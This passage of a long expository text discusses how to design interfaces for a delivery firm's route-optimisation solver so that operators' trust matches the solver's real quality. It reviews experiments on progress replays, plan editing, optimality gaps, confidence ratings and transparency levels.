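It would also take the firm a long time to find out which case it was in. With the original figures, the margin of error on the average saving is about 1 km either way after 100 plans and about 0.5 km after 400. At one plan a day, 250 days a year, 400 plans take more than a year and a half. Even if the saving is real, it comes to 125 km a year, and if each override takes ten minutes, the operator spends about 21 hours a year achieving it.

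### Limits and records for the van firm

A limit based on the solver's own formula can block useful overrides and allow pointless ones. The solver calculates that Thursday's detour round the market adds 6 km, because its data show the street as open. A 3 km limit would block this detour but allow a pointless one that adds 2 km. The firm could instead have operators preview and confirm every override, and also give a reason for any that adds more than 3 km. Operators still could not override load limits, whatever their reason.

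The preview should use the same code that scores the solver's plans, and it should show late deliveries as well as distance. It could also offer to re-optimise around the change. An operator who moves the bakery by hand might add 4 km, while the solver could make the same move adding only 1 km by also moving the florist.

For each override, the firm should keep the original and changed plans, the preview, the reason and what happened on the road. If "street closed" appears every Thursday, someone can correct the data so that operators no longer have to make that override. If "too hard to load" keeps appearing, the solver may need a new constraint. A short list of reasons with space for a note will probably work better than requiring a long explanation, though people in a hurry may still pick whichever reason comes first.

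The firm cannot tell from the record how the rejected plan would have turned out. For low-stakes changes, it could copy Zalando and use the solver's plan on a few randomly chosen mornings, with the operators' agreement, then compare the distances the vans actually drive. It should exclude any override that concerns safety or a road the operator knows is closed.

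## Showing the solver's progress and letting operators test its solutions

Before overriding a plan, an operator has to judge whether it needs changing, which is hard to do from the finished plan alone. A designer can help by replaying the solver's search, so that the operator sees how the solver reached the plan. The designer can also let the operator test the solver's work by editing a trial copy of the plan to see whether any change shortens it. After testing, the operator may send out the solver's plan unchanged.

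Replaying the solver's progress follows Lee and See's advice to show intermediate results in a form operators can understand. Liu and colleagues at Monash University tested this replay, and letting people edit solutions, in two routing experiments. The replay raised people's trust in a poor solver without good reason, while editing helped them tell better solvers from worse ones.

### The electricians and the simulated solvers

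Participants judged schedules for electricians who visit customers. Apart from the length of the visits, this is the van firm's problem.

The researchers needed to know how good each plan was, so they prepared the plans in advance. They ran a real solver on each problem for up to 30 minutes and kept the best plan it found. Then they ran it again with an added constraint that made the result 15 or 30 per cent worse than that plan. In the experiments, a "good solver" always returned the best plan, a "medium solver" the 15 per cent worse one and a "poor solver" the 30 per cent worse one. All three appeared to take the same time.

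The screen showed each electrician's route in its own colour on a map. Below it, a timeline marked every visit inside the customer's time window, and a bar broke the total distance down by electrician. Participants rated every plan from 1 to 7. After seeing all of a solver's plans, they answered seven questions about the solver on the same scale:

- how properly it did its job
- how well they understood its strategy
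- how far they could count on it
- how consistently it performed
- how satisfied they were with it
- how much faith they had in it for future problems
- how much they trusted it overall

### Watching the solver improve its plan

The first experiment had 28 participants, mostly students and researchers. Half counted as experts because they knew something about optimisation or had worked with routing problems before. Everyone judged both the good solver and the poor solver, with and without a display of the solver's progress, and saw four plans in each case, two with 8 customers and two with 15.

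Participants watched a replay of the solver's search. Each time the solver found a shorter plan, the map changed to show the new routes and a line chart added a point for their total distance.

With the display, people felt that they understood both solvers better. They also gave the poor solver significantly higher ratings for the quality of its plans, doing its job, dependability, faith in its future performance and overall trust, and experts were significantly more satisfied with it. The good solver's ratings for plan quality and trust did not change significantly, perhaps because they were already high. So the display narrowed the difference in trust between the two solvers, although only the good one deserved to be trusted.

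When both solvers had the display, 13 of the 28 participants trusted the poor one more than the good one, compared with 5 without the display. Expertise gave little protection, since 6 of the 13 were experts. The counts may include ties, because Liu's doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Effective User Interfaces for Human-in-the-loop Optimisation* (2019), labels the corresponding chart as showing ratings that were "equal or better". If so, the display led some people to see no difference between the solvers, which is still a serious error when one solver's plans are 30 per cent longer.

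The display seems to have affected people's opinion of the solver more than their opinion of its plans. When both solvers had the display, only 6 of the 28 people thought the poor solver's plans were at least as good as the good solver's, compared with 2 when neither had it. So at least seven people must have rated the poor solver's plans lower but trusted it at least as much as the good solver.

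Of the 28 participants, 21 called the chart useful, and one said the line was "clearly dropping down, which convinces me that the solver is doing its work properly". Participants spent nearly 100 seconds judging each plan. Three-quarters of the 24 recorded with an eye tracker looked at the chart for more than 4 of those seconds on average, which is long enough to see that a line is falling.

Opinions like these can mislead a designer. Before the experiments, Liu had asked four people to review a prototype with the same kind of display, and all four found it useful. One said it increased their trust, and another compared it to the spinning cursor on a loading web page, which makes people feel that something is working. In the thesis, Liu counts these comments as strong support for showing progress, but in a later chapter, after the experiment, advises against using the animation and line chart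 alone to gain trust.

### Why a falling curve misleads

Suppose two solvers plan the van firm's round on the same morning, both starting from a rough plan of 200 km. One stops at 130 km and the other at 100 km. Both charts fall steeply and then level off, and nothing on the first chart shows that a 100 km plan was possible. The operator needs to know how close the solver's plan is to the best one, but the curve shows only how much the solver has improved on its starting plan.

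The size of the reduction in distance is a poor guide too, because it depends on how bad the starting plan was. Suppose the shortest possible plan is 100 km. A solver that goes from 260 km to 130 km has halved the distance, but its plan is still 30 km longer than necessary. Another that starts at 110 km and reaches 100 km has found the best possible plan, even though it saved only 9 per cent.

Participants apparently inferred good performance from visible effort. Lee and See describe this kind of inference, in which people who lack one sort of information about a machine infer it from another. A replay could enable operators to describe what happened during a run, as the van firm requires, and still make their forecasts of the solver's success less accurate.

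Liu and colleagues adjusted the vertical axis of the charts in this experiment so that the line had a similar slope for every problem and solver, and always dropped through about a third of the chart's height. They did this because people in pilot trials had been quick to judge a solver by the slope. The adjustment was a reasonable way to exclude an accidental cue, but it also removed a difference that might have helped people recognise the poor solver.

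The scaling probably explains part of the over-trust, but is unlikely to explain all of it. On a common scale, the poor solver's line might have fallen less far, and participants might have rated it lower. But while similar slopes can stop people from telling two charts apart, the poor solver's ratings rose above their level without a chart. Participants still had the map, the timeline and the total distance, which had been enough for most of them to prefer the good solver. They must have taken the falling line, or the moving map, as a sign that the solver was good.

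Participants always saw the chart and the animation together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A follow-up study could show each on its own, and compare the adjusted axis with one that starts at zero and stays the same for both solvers. Until someone runs that study, designers should be especially careful with charting software that fits the axis to the data, because it can make a fall from 200 km to 130 km look the same as a fall from 200 km to 100 km.

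One experiment with one display does not refute the advice to show intermediate results. They can also help an operator decide when to stop a search, which people did fairly well in the guided-search experiments at Mitsubishi. They might also reveal that a solver never moves customers between two particular vans. But the advice as written requires only that operators can understand the results, and participants easily understood a falling line. A designer should also ask whether the display would look different if the solver were poor.

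### Testing a plan by trying to beat it

The second experiment had 30 new participants in three groups of ten, each with five experts and five non-experts. They judged six plans from each of the good, medium and poor solvers, with up to five minutes per plan. One group could only look at the plans. The manual group could drag a customer to a different place in an electrician's round or to another electrician, and saw the new total distance at once. The third group could do the same and also had a re-optimise button for each electrician.

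The button put one electrician's customers in the best possible order. The software could check every order with little computing because each electrician had few customers. The button was available only when a better order existed, so when it was grey and the round met every time window, the participant knew that no reordering would shorten that round. A grey button did not show whether moving customers between electricians would help.

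Both editing groups also had a row of bars showing the distance of each version they had tried. Red bars marked versions that broke a constraint, and clicking any bar restored that version, so participants could undo a bad edit.

Of the ten people who could only look, five trusted the medium solver more than the good one, and two trusted the poor solver more than the good one. Nobody with the re-optimise button made either mistake. If the groups were alike to begin with, chance would produce a difference as large as five against none only about 3 times in 100.

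The average ratings fit this pattern. People with the button trusted the good solver significantly more, and the medium solver significantly less, than people who could only look. Their trust in the poor solver was not significantly different, probably because its plans looked bad enough without editing. The manual group also trusted the good solver significantly more than the medium one, but its ratings did not differ significantly from either other group's, so it is unclear how much the button adds to dragging alone.

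The number of plans that participants managed to improve helps to explain the ratings:

| Solver | Plans improved by the manual group, out of 6 | Plans improved by the re-optimise group, out of 6 | Average shortening in the re-optimise group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None | One case in the whole group | 3.8% |
| Medium (15% worse) | 2.4 on average | 3 | 7.7% |
| Poor (30% worse) | 3.6 on average | 5 | 10.5% |

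The good solver's plans were the best found in 30 minutes but had not been proven to be the best possible, and they were improved on once. Most of the improvements to the other solvers' plans came from dragging. On average, the button produced 0.7 of the 3 improved medium plans and 2 of the 5 improved poor ones.

### What a failed attempt is worth

Liu and colleagues attribute the result to verification. In their account, people start out trusting all solvers equally, then trust a solver more if they cannot improve its plans and less if they can. One participant who could edit said, "Verifying makes you confident. Confidence leads to trust," and most of the others in that group gave the same reason.

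Some simple probability shows why an edit is better evidence than a falling curve. Suppose the van operator thinks the firm's solver is equally likely to be as good as the good solver or as weak as the medium one. Going by the re-optimise group, people can improve about half of the medium solver's plans and almost none of the good solver's. If the operator tries to improve today's plan and fails, the chance that the solver is the good one becomes

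1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

The chance that the operator has the better solver rises from 50 to 67 per cent after one failed attempt to improve a plan. After six failed attempts on six different plans, it is 1 / (1 + 0.5⁶), or about 98 per cent. Watching the falling curve, however often, leaves the chance at 50 per cent because both solvers always produce a falling curve.

An operator learns even more from a successful edit, because edits rarely improve the good solver's plans. The firm also gets a shorter plan.

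The figure for six attempts is optimistic because it assumes that each failure is independent of the others. An operator who never thinks of exchanging whole districts will miss that improvement every morning, so six failures of the same kind provide little more evidence than one.

Trust rose for the good solver and fell for the medium one, which suggests that control did not simply make people feel better about the software. Liu's thesis mentions earlier research on an "illusion of control", in which people tended to trust a system more when it gave them enough controls. That effect alone should have raised trust in every solver. Most of the experiments on adjustable forecasts could not compare good and bad algorithms in this way, because they did not include a bad one.

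Extra attention may explain some of the benefit. Non-experts spent significantly longer on each solver when they could edit its plans, so they may have noticed more because they looked for longer. Experts spent about the same time in all three groups. The reason for the benefit matters to a designer who wants to know whether a two-minute inspection would work as well as an editing tool.

### Where the editing test can fail

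A careless test would not reveal that the van firm's 130 km plan can be shortened. An operator who drags one eastern customer to the other van sees the total rise, puts the customer back and concludes that the plan is good. But the hill climber has already tried every such move, so the failed move is no evidence for this. To find the saving, the operator has to notice on the map that both vans cross the town, and keep moving customers even though the first move makes the plan longer.

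Reordering a single round would not reveal this plan's weakness either. A button that re-optimises two vans together would be much more useful here, because it could exchange customers between them. It would need more computing time and a solver that accepts such requests, but an operator could run it on any pair of vans whose routes cross.

The weaker plans in the experiment may have been easier to improve than a real solver's plans. Liu and colleagues made them by holding back a good solver, so the plans may have contained faults that a single move would fix. A real heuristic usually stops only when its own small moves no longer help. If the experiment's plans were easier to improve, operators would improve fewer than half of a real solver's plans that are 15 per cent too long, and each failed attempt would be weaker evidence than the calculation above suggests.

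Operators' own skill also limits how well they can test a solver's solutions. Kefalidou (2017), in *When immediate interactive Feedback Boosts Optimization Problem Solving*, had postgraduates build delivery routes without a solver, for problems with 33 to 45 locations and a weight limit for each vehicle. Routes built on paper were on average 15.4 per cent longer than the best known ones, and those built with a computer tool that warned people as soon as they broke a constraint were 10.6 per cent longer. People whose own routes are 10 per cent too long will probably not notice that a solver's are 5 per cent too long, although improving a finished plan is easier than building one.

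Kefalidou's results also suggest what an editing tool should display. A third group had the same warnings, plus the running length of each route and planning aids, such as a way to group nearby customers. Their routes were 9.3 per cent too long, which was not significantly better than with warnings alone. In a separate experiment, returning faulty solutions for correction after people had finished did not improve their routes. Immediate warnings therefore seem worth including, but they may not account for all of the improvement over paper, because the paper group also lacked the tool's automatic drawing and arithmetic. On the two larger problems, people using either version of the tool took longer than those working on paper.

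The Monash experiments had only ten people in each editing group, and 25 of the 30 participants were in their twenties. Participants also lost nothing by trusting a bad plan, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to work where mistakes have serious consequences.

The task also had a single clear objective, so participants always knew whether an edit had helped. When an operator also cares about drivers' waiting times, some failed edits will reflect the operator's priorities more than the solver's quality.

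The experiments measured only the order in which people trusted the solvers. This is evidence about resolution but not calibration, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to plans that are 15 per cent too long. Someone who rated the three solvers 7, 6 and 5 could have the order right and still trust all of them too much.

Liu's thesis recommends combining feedback with interaction, but its experiments did not test the progress display together with interaction. The second experiment left out the replay and the falling line, and the row of bars showed only the solver's final plan and the participant's edits. It is still unknown whether an hour of editing would undo the over-trust that a replay creates. A cautious designer would leave the replay out, or offer it only after the operator has judged the plan.

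### Explaining the plan

A tool can also do the testing itself and report the result as an explanation. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Terranova, which makes software for utilities. The tool helps staff repair a schedule of field jobs when, for example, a worker calls in sick. The goal is to minimise the busiest worker's combined working time and travel.

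Their method treats each assignment as an argument and looks for attacks between arguments. For the van firm, "van 2 serves the bakery" attacks "van 3 serves the bakery", because only one van can go. An assignment attacks itself if the worker lacks a skill the job requires. The tool also adds or removes attacks when moving one job, or swapping two, would lower the highest cost. The pattern of attacks shows which assignment is at fault, so the tool can show the user what is wrong with the schedule and suggest a change.

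Leigh and colleagues prove that a schedule passes the check on costs exactly when it is valid and no such move or swap would improve it. Every optimal schedule passes, but so do some suboptimal ones. In effect, the explanation certifies a local optimum. The van firm's 130 km plan would pass a similar check on total distance.

In a trial, 28 Terranova employees corrected faulty schedules, half of them by hand and half with the tool. They answered correctly 74 per cent of the time with the tool and 54 per cent by hand, and the median time per question fell from 368 to 71 seconds. The improvement in accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the tool's own checks to decide whether a schedule was correct. They did not measure trust.

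Two of the questions show what happens when a tool checks only small changes. In one, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best available, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standard. In the other, a job needed two instruments held by different workers. Moving the job between them could not help, and the tool got stuck in a loop. Only 29 per cent of respondents found the solution, which was to move an instrument.

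Explanations can raise trust as well as performance. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. The software used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones. Some of its recommended settings were slightly wrong. The explanations showed which settings to leave alone and a likely range for the others.

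Participants cooked 29 per cent of their eggs perfectly without explanations and 54 per cent with them. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2. The format of the explanation (bar chart, list of rules or short text) made no significant difference. But everyone worked without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The higher trust may have been justified, since the explanations gave people useful advice. But Chakraborty and colleagues did not vary the quality of the optimiser, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted a bad one less. The Monash replay also raised trust and felt informative, and the problem with it became apparent only when it was tested with a poor solver.

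An explanation can lower trust when it exposes a fault that people can recognise. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ribeiro and others on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. People trusted a bad classifier substantially less once they saw the explanation for its decisions, because they knew enough about the subject to tell that the reasons were wrong. It is harder to explain why a route is the best one, and an operator might not understand the explanation. Liu and colleagues suspect that people find the result of an edit easier to grasp than a written explanation, but they have not tested this.

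The length of an explanation also matters to readers. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people compared explanations of how software had scheduled some meetings. They strongly preferred the shorter ones, and the preference grew with the difference in length. A designer who shortens an explanation should be careful about what to cut. "No better plan found" is short, but an operator could easily read it as "no better plan exists". The van firm's tool could display "Tried moving each customer to another van. Did not try exchanging districts", which is still brief and shows the operator where to start testing.

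## Displaying solution quality, reliability and changing conditions

An operator who fails to improve a plan by editing it still doesn't know how much shorter it could be. A proven lower bound, such as the 95 km for the van firm's round, limits the possible reduction, and finding it requires no editing.

### Reading the optimality gap

The optimality gap expresses this limit as a share of the plan's distance. It is 35/130, or about 27 per cent, for the 130 km plan and 5/100, or 5 per cent, for the 100 km plan. The 100 km plan is the shortest possible, but its gap is above zero because the solver has not proved this. The gap therefore shows the most that a plan could improve, which may be more than is really possible. The 130 km plan, for example, could be shortened by only 30 km, although its gap allows for 35 km.

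A display in kilometres is probably clearer than one in percentages. Some solvers divide the gap by the bound instead of the plan's distance, which turns the same 35 km into 37 per cent. "At most 35 km too long" avoids this ambiguity, and operators are less likely to mistake it for a probability.

The gap can shrink while the plan stays the same. If the bound rises from 60 km to 95 km and the plan stays at 130 km, the gap falls from 54 to 27 per cent. An operator who sees only the percentage may think that the solver has found a shorter plan. Unlike a falling distance curve, however, a falling gap is evidence of quality, because the solver has ruled out some possible improvements. Showing the distance and the bound separately makes clear which changed.

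Some methods, such as hill climbing, produce no bound, and others may produce one that is far too low to be useful. For example, if the farthest customer is 20 km from the depot, some van has to drive there and back, so no plan can be shorter than 40 km. This bound gives the 130 km plan a gap of 69 per cent and the best possible plan a gap of 60 per cent. An operator would learn almost nothing from these figures and might lose trust in a solver that had found the best plan. The firm could show the bound only if it has usually come within, say, 10 per cent of the best plans found overnight. Otherwise, the screen could compare the plan with past results, as long as the label does not call the comparison a proof.

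A gap also covers only what is in the formula. A plan with a gap of zero can still send a van into the Thursday market if the formula leaves the market out. When the formula combines several goals, the gap combines them too. Suppose the score is the distance in kilometres plus 10 points for each late visit. A 115 km plan with one late visit scores 125, and with a bound of 115 its gap is 8 per cent. The operator cannot tell from the gap whether the 10-point difference represents 10 km of driving or one late visit. A label should state what the gap includes and which known concerns, such as drivers' waiting time, it leaves out.

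The argument for displaying an optimality gap is based on its mathematical meaning. Experiments on displays have mostly tested reliability and confidence instead, so it is uncertain how well operators would interpret a gap.

### Past performance by type of situation

A bound describes one plan, while a record of past plans shows how often the solver does well. Suppose the van firm's overnight reruns cover 100 mornings, and a plan counts as a success if it is within 5 per cent of the best one found later.

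| Type of morning | Mornings | Successes | Worst plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide time windows | 70 | 56 (80%) | 9 km too long |
| Tight time windows | 30 | 4 (13%) | 34 km too long |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 34 km too long |

An operator who knows only the overall success rate of 60 per cent underestimates the solver by 20 points on mornings with wide windows and overestimates it by 47 points on mornings with tight ones. That operator will spend time checking good plans and send out bad ones. The overall rate can also fall when the solver has not changed. If four in five December mornings have tight windows, it drops to about 27 per cent.

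Dividing the record too finely creates a different problem, because each category then has too few cases to give a reliable rate. With 4 successes in 30, the true rate could be from roughly 5 to 30 per cent. If the firm also divided the record by weekday and by two sizes of fleet, it would have 20 categories with an average of five mornings in each. Showing "4 of 30" instead of "13 per cent" at least lets the operator see how little evidence there is.

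The record is also only as reliable as the overnight search. If the same solver gets stuck in the same local optimum at night, the firm will record a bad plan as a success. Using a different solver for the reruns reduces this risk.

In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga based their design on the idea that reliability depends on conditions. Their software proposed which aircraft should intercept an intruder, using criteria they chose after repeated interviews with four experts. They recommended that such tools warn users about missing or unreliable data, conditions the algorithm's designers did not plan for, and factors the algorithm leaves out. Users could then check a plan briefly when conditions were good and more thoroughly when they were not. This is a design proposal, and they support its benefits only by argument.

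At the van firm, the tool might warn that the traffic data are three hours old or that the formula does not include road closures. If the solver's record covers rounds of 60 to 80 customers and the Christmas round has 140, the screen should show "no record for rounds this large" instead of the usual average. After a breakdown at 10 a.m., the tool should also stop showing the record for full morning rounds, since the solver is now working on a different problem. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) likewise argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to recalibrate their trust when a system's performance fluctuates.

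### Confidence that changes from case to case

A tool can also rate its confidence in each piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A decision aid helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

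The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, which is direct evidence of better calibration.

But many of these pilots apparently rejected low-confidence advice every time, even though it was sometimes correct (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). If there are only two options and low-confidence advice is right 60 per cent of the time, someone who always rejects it will be right in only 40 per cent of those cases.

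Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from confidence information. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw how confident the program was in each recommendation. It was right 90 per cent of the time when it was "highly" confident and 60 per cent of the time when it was "somewhat" confident.

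These labels changed how often students agreed with the program but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Students with labels accepted 89 per cent of the correct recommendations and rejected 72 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 88 and 73 per cent for students without labels. On missions where the program was highly confident, students accepted more of its correct advice (91 per cent, against 87 when it was somewhat confident) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64 per cent, against 74).

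The students may have had little to gain from a confidence rating, because in practice missions without recommendations they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time, which was better than the program. A confidence rating might help a van operator more, since the operator cannot find the shortest route by inspection, but this experiment gives no direct evidence of that.

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that people followed stated confidence closely. They showed 41 students radar images for one second each, then displayed an aid's confidence of 25, 50 or 75 per cent that a target was present. Targets appeared at those same rates. With clear images, students reported a target about 34, 52 and 77 per cent of the time, respectively.

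Spain and Bliss also warn that false alarms became more common as confidence rose. With clear images, students wrongly reported a target in 26 per cent of the empty images at the lowest confidence and 63 per cent at the highest. However, only 6 of every 24 images were empty at the highest confidence, compared with 18 at the lowest. The rates therefore amount to about four false alarms per 24 images at the highest confidence and five at the lowest. Someone who expects more targets should report more of them, so the higher rate is weak evidence of blind trust.

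More worryingly, when the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50 or 75 per cent, students were more likely to report a target if the researchers had described the aid as advanced than if they had called it obsolete. The two aids displayed the same confidence and were equally accurate.

Confidence ratings can help only if they match accuracy. Meyers, Murry and colleagues, in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, had 130 people check a program's labels on pictures of cats and dogs. A green border meant the program's confidence was at least 80 per cent, and a yellow border meant it was lower. For some participants the program's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, while for others it was high even when the label was wrong. In written comments, people in the first group noted far more often that the program was accurate when its confidence was high. The two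 groups described its overall performance similarly, so a general question about performance might have missed the difference. These findings are counts of comments without significance tests, but Meyers and colleagues also cite related experiments in which people performed better with the well-calibrated program.

The van firm could base its confidence ratings on the record of similar mornings and check them in the same way. If the ratings are accurate, about 40 of every 50 mornings rated at 80 per cent should succeed. The optimality gap cannot replace this rating, because it gives a bound on how bad a plan can be but not the chance that the plan is good.

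### Showing reliability alongside the algorithm

Two experiments on planning tools combined differences in reliability with explanations of the algorithm. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, a doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University, Oduor (2006) had 90 students manage a simulated city with advice from a planning aid. For some students, each suggestion had a 75 per cent chance of being good, and for the others, 25 per cent. A third of the students saw the aid's algorithm as text, a third saw it as a diagram with a written suggestion, and a third did not see it.

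All the students saw how many errors the aid made and what percentage of its suggestions were correct, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying reliability helped. The students noticed the difference in quality. After practice with a perfect aid, their ratings of the aid's reliability on a five-point scale fell by 0.64 with the poor aid and 0.34 with the better one.

The effects of showing people the algorithm were mixed. The text version best preserved people's sense that they understood the aid, while the diagram best preserved their attachment to the aid. Neither the format nor the aid's reliability significantly affected ratings of faith or technical competence. People who saw the diagram followed more suggestions from the better aid than from the poor one (8.8 against 5.9 on average), as a designer would hope. But this difference was only just significant, and Oduor found no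 significant difference in the other two groups.

*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, the truck-dispatching experiment with aids of differing accuracy, also varied the explanation of the algorithm. Before starting, the 247 participants received a written explanation, a flowchart, tables of worked examples or no explanation.

The researchers predicted that more detailed explanations would raise trust, but they reported no result for this prediction. Participants' preferences depended on how the researchers asked about them. When participants ranked the three explanations, 40 per cent put the written one first and 28 per cent the tables. In written comments, 40 per cent favoured the tables and 32 per cent the written explanation. Participants rated the flowchart the hardest to understand.

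People tended to trust more accurate aids more, but accuracy explained only 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of the variation in trust within each of the experiment's four scenarios. People who said they knew a lot about algorithms or route planning trusted the aids more and performed worse, so designers should not assume that experienced users need less help.

Participants performed worse with imperfect aids, and the researchers suggested this was because they anchored on the wrong recommendations. The drop could reflect the loss of a correct answer just as much, since anyone who accepted the perfect aid's plan automatically got the best score and nobody worked without an aid for comparison.

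### What the transparency model asks for

The displays so far deal with how good a plan or solver is. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, give a broader account of what people need to know about an agent, by which they mean software that acts or plans with some independence. Their model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, has three levels:

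- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the vans, this is the plan itself and the goal of minimising distance.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, for example that the bakery is on van 2 because van 3 has no space left.
- Level 3 covers the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that is, for example that van 2 should reach the bakery at 10.52 but could be ten minutes later in heavy traffic.

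The model's structure comes from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive a situation, understand it and then predict what will happen, with each level building on the one before. However, Chen and colleagues do not require all three levels. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust when the agent is unreliable. They also expect extra information to add to an operator's workload, though a tool can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator.

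For optimisation, the designer has to add a bound or a comparison with other plans to the model, as with an ecological display. Predicting what a plan will achieve does not establish whether another plan would achieve more.

### How much information helps

*The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, each with 60 people, that compared three amounts of information. Participants guided a team of soldiers through a town, choosing between three routes at each of ten points. Those with the least information saw routes coloured green, yellow or red according to how much energy or time each required. A second group also saw exact figures and a bar graph, and a third saw all of this plus a graph of predicted resource use for the rest of the mission.

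In the first experiment, participants had to manage only the soldiers' energy. Everyone succeeded, and the extra information made no significant difference to energy use or total decision time. The second experiment added a robot whose battery and fuel also had to last. Of the 20 people who saw only colours, 12 ran too low on one of these, compared with 8 of the 40 who had more information. So the extra information was useful when participants had several resources to balance.

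The added information also took time to read. In the second experiment, people who saw only colours spent a total of 92 seconds on their ten decisions, compared with 158 seconds for those who also saw figures and 183 for those who saw figures and predictions. Adding figures to the colours therefore took about 7 more seconds per decision on average, which is a small delay in return for fewer failures. By the tenth decision, the three groups took about the same time. The case for the prediction graph is weaker because most participants did not find it useful, though Wright and colleagues note that the participants' training may have been inadequate.

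When shown the most information, participants no longer agreed on which part of the screen to use, and people who failed had often relied on unsuitable parts. Wright and colleagues had expected more information to raise trust but did not report that it did. Their software did not recommend a route, so the experiments cannot show whether information helps people reject bad advice.

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues did test this, by also having every student work with two levels of transparency. At the lower level, students saw how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. At the higher level, they also saw how it had scored both vehicles on each of these and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. With more information, students accepted 91 per cent of correct recommendations, compared with about 86 per cent with less. They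 were also about a second faster, felt less busy and trusted the program more. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, doing so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent with less information.

The design of the display may explain part of this. When the program left out the rain, its graph had no rain symbol, so students had to notice that the symbol was missing. A better display might list every condition on the map and mark the ones the program had left out. The van firm's tool could do this with road closures from the council's website.

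Reviews of such experiments are fairly positive. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and others in which more transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only if the automation is usually right.

Newer experiments have not always shown the same benefit. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, used nearly the same vehicle task in two experiments, with 73 and 88 people. More information did not improve people's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. But when the researchers pooled these results with their earlier work on the task, they still found that more information improved accuracy, saved time, reduced workload and raised trust.

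They also let people choose when to see the extra information, expecting that people would read it more carefully if they had asked for it. People asked for it on 41 per cent of missions, and in the first experiment they asked more often on missions they considered difficult. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy, and in the first experiment it was associated with a higher workload. About a fifth of participants across the two experiments never asked for the information.

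More detail can also slow people down or make a display seem harder to follow. Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, varied how much detail people saw about software that helped them plan searches for someone lost in the wilderness. In the first of two studies, the most detailed version led to the most accurate but slowest decisions. Participants' ratings of the software's transparency rose with more detail and then fell at the highest level, while trust levelled off. In the second study, however, the most detailed version got higher transparency ratings than the other fixed versions and the highest overall trust.

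Wang suggests that people may read any reasonable disclosure as a sign of good intentions. If so, a detailed display could raise trust in a poor solver as easily as in a good one, much as the replay did in the Monash experiment. The second study also tested a display that adjusted its detail to the user's current trust. Trust grew almost as quickly and as much as it did with the most detailed version. The adjustable display saves screen space, but this result does not show that users' trust was accurate.

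### Comparing alternative plans

Operators can judge a plan more easily when they can compare it with another. St. John and colleagues recommended showing several options on the map, along with each option's score on every criterion, the software's first choice and any secondary problems. Users could then open the underlying data.

When goals conflict, the designer can plot the Pareto frontier, the set of plans that no other known plan matches or beats on every goal. The van firm's plans of 100 km with three late visits, 115 km with one and 120 km with none are all on the frontier. A 125 km plan with one late visit is not, because the 115 km plan is shorter and has the same number of late visits. On a chart of distance against late visits, the operator can see that avoiding the last late visit adds 5 km. The chart also shows the 115 km compromise that the penalty slider could not produce.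 In their review of displays for military software, *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) include charts of this kind and side-by-side comparisons of two plans.

How much an operator can learn from comparing plans depends on which plans the tool shows. If a poor solver offers plans of 130 km and 138 km, the first looks like a good choice. Marking the proven lower bound of 95 km on the same scale would show that both might be much too long. Adding the operator's own best plan would give a more practical comparison. The tool should also leave out near-duplicates, because five plans that differ by one customer give the operator little choice.

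### What belongs on the first screen

The van operator needs some of this information every morning and the rest only occasionally. Hiding the rest behind a button saves reading time, but many participants in the vehicle experiments rarely or never asked for the extra information. Anything that should change an operator's decision therefore belongs on the first screen.

On a Thursday with tight time windows, that screen might read: "130 km. At most 35 km too long. On mornings like this, 4 of 30 plans came within 5 per cent of the best found later. Road closures not included." The operator could read this in a few seconds and would have reason to look for a shorter plan and to check the market street. The operator could press a button to see the solver's reasoning for each customer, the full record and the Pareto chart.

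## Preparing operators and keeping their trust accurate over time

A good first screen shows how well the solver performs today, but an operator's trust also depends on what they have seen it do in the past and what they heard about it before they started. Their trust therefore takes time to adjust when the solver gets better or worse.

### Why trust lags behind capability

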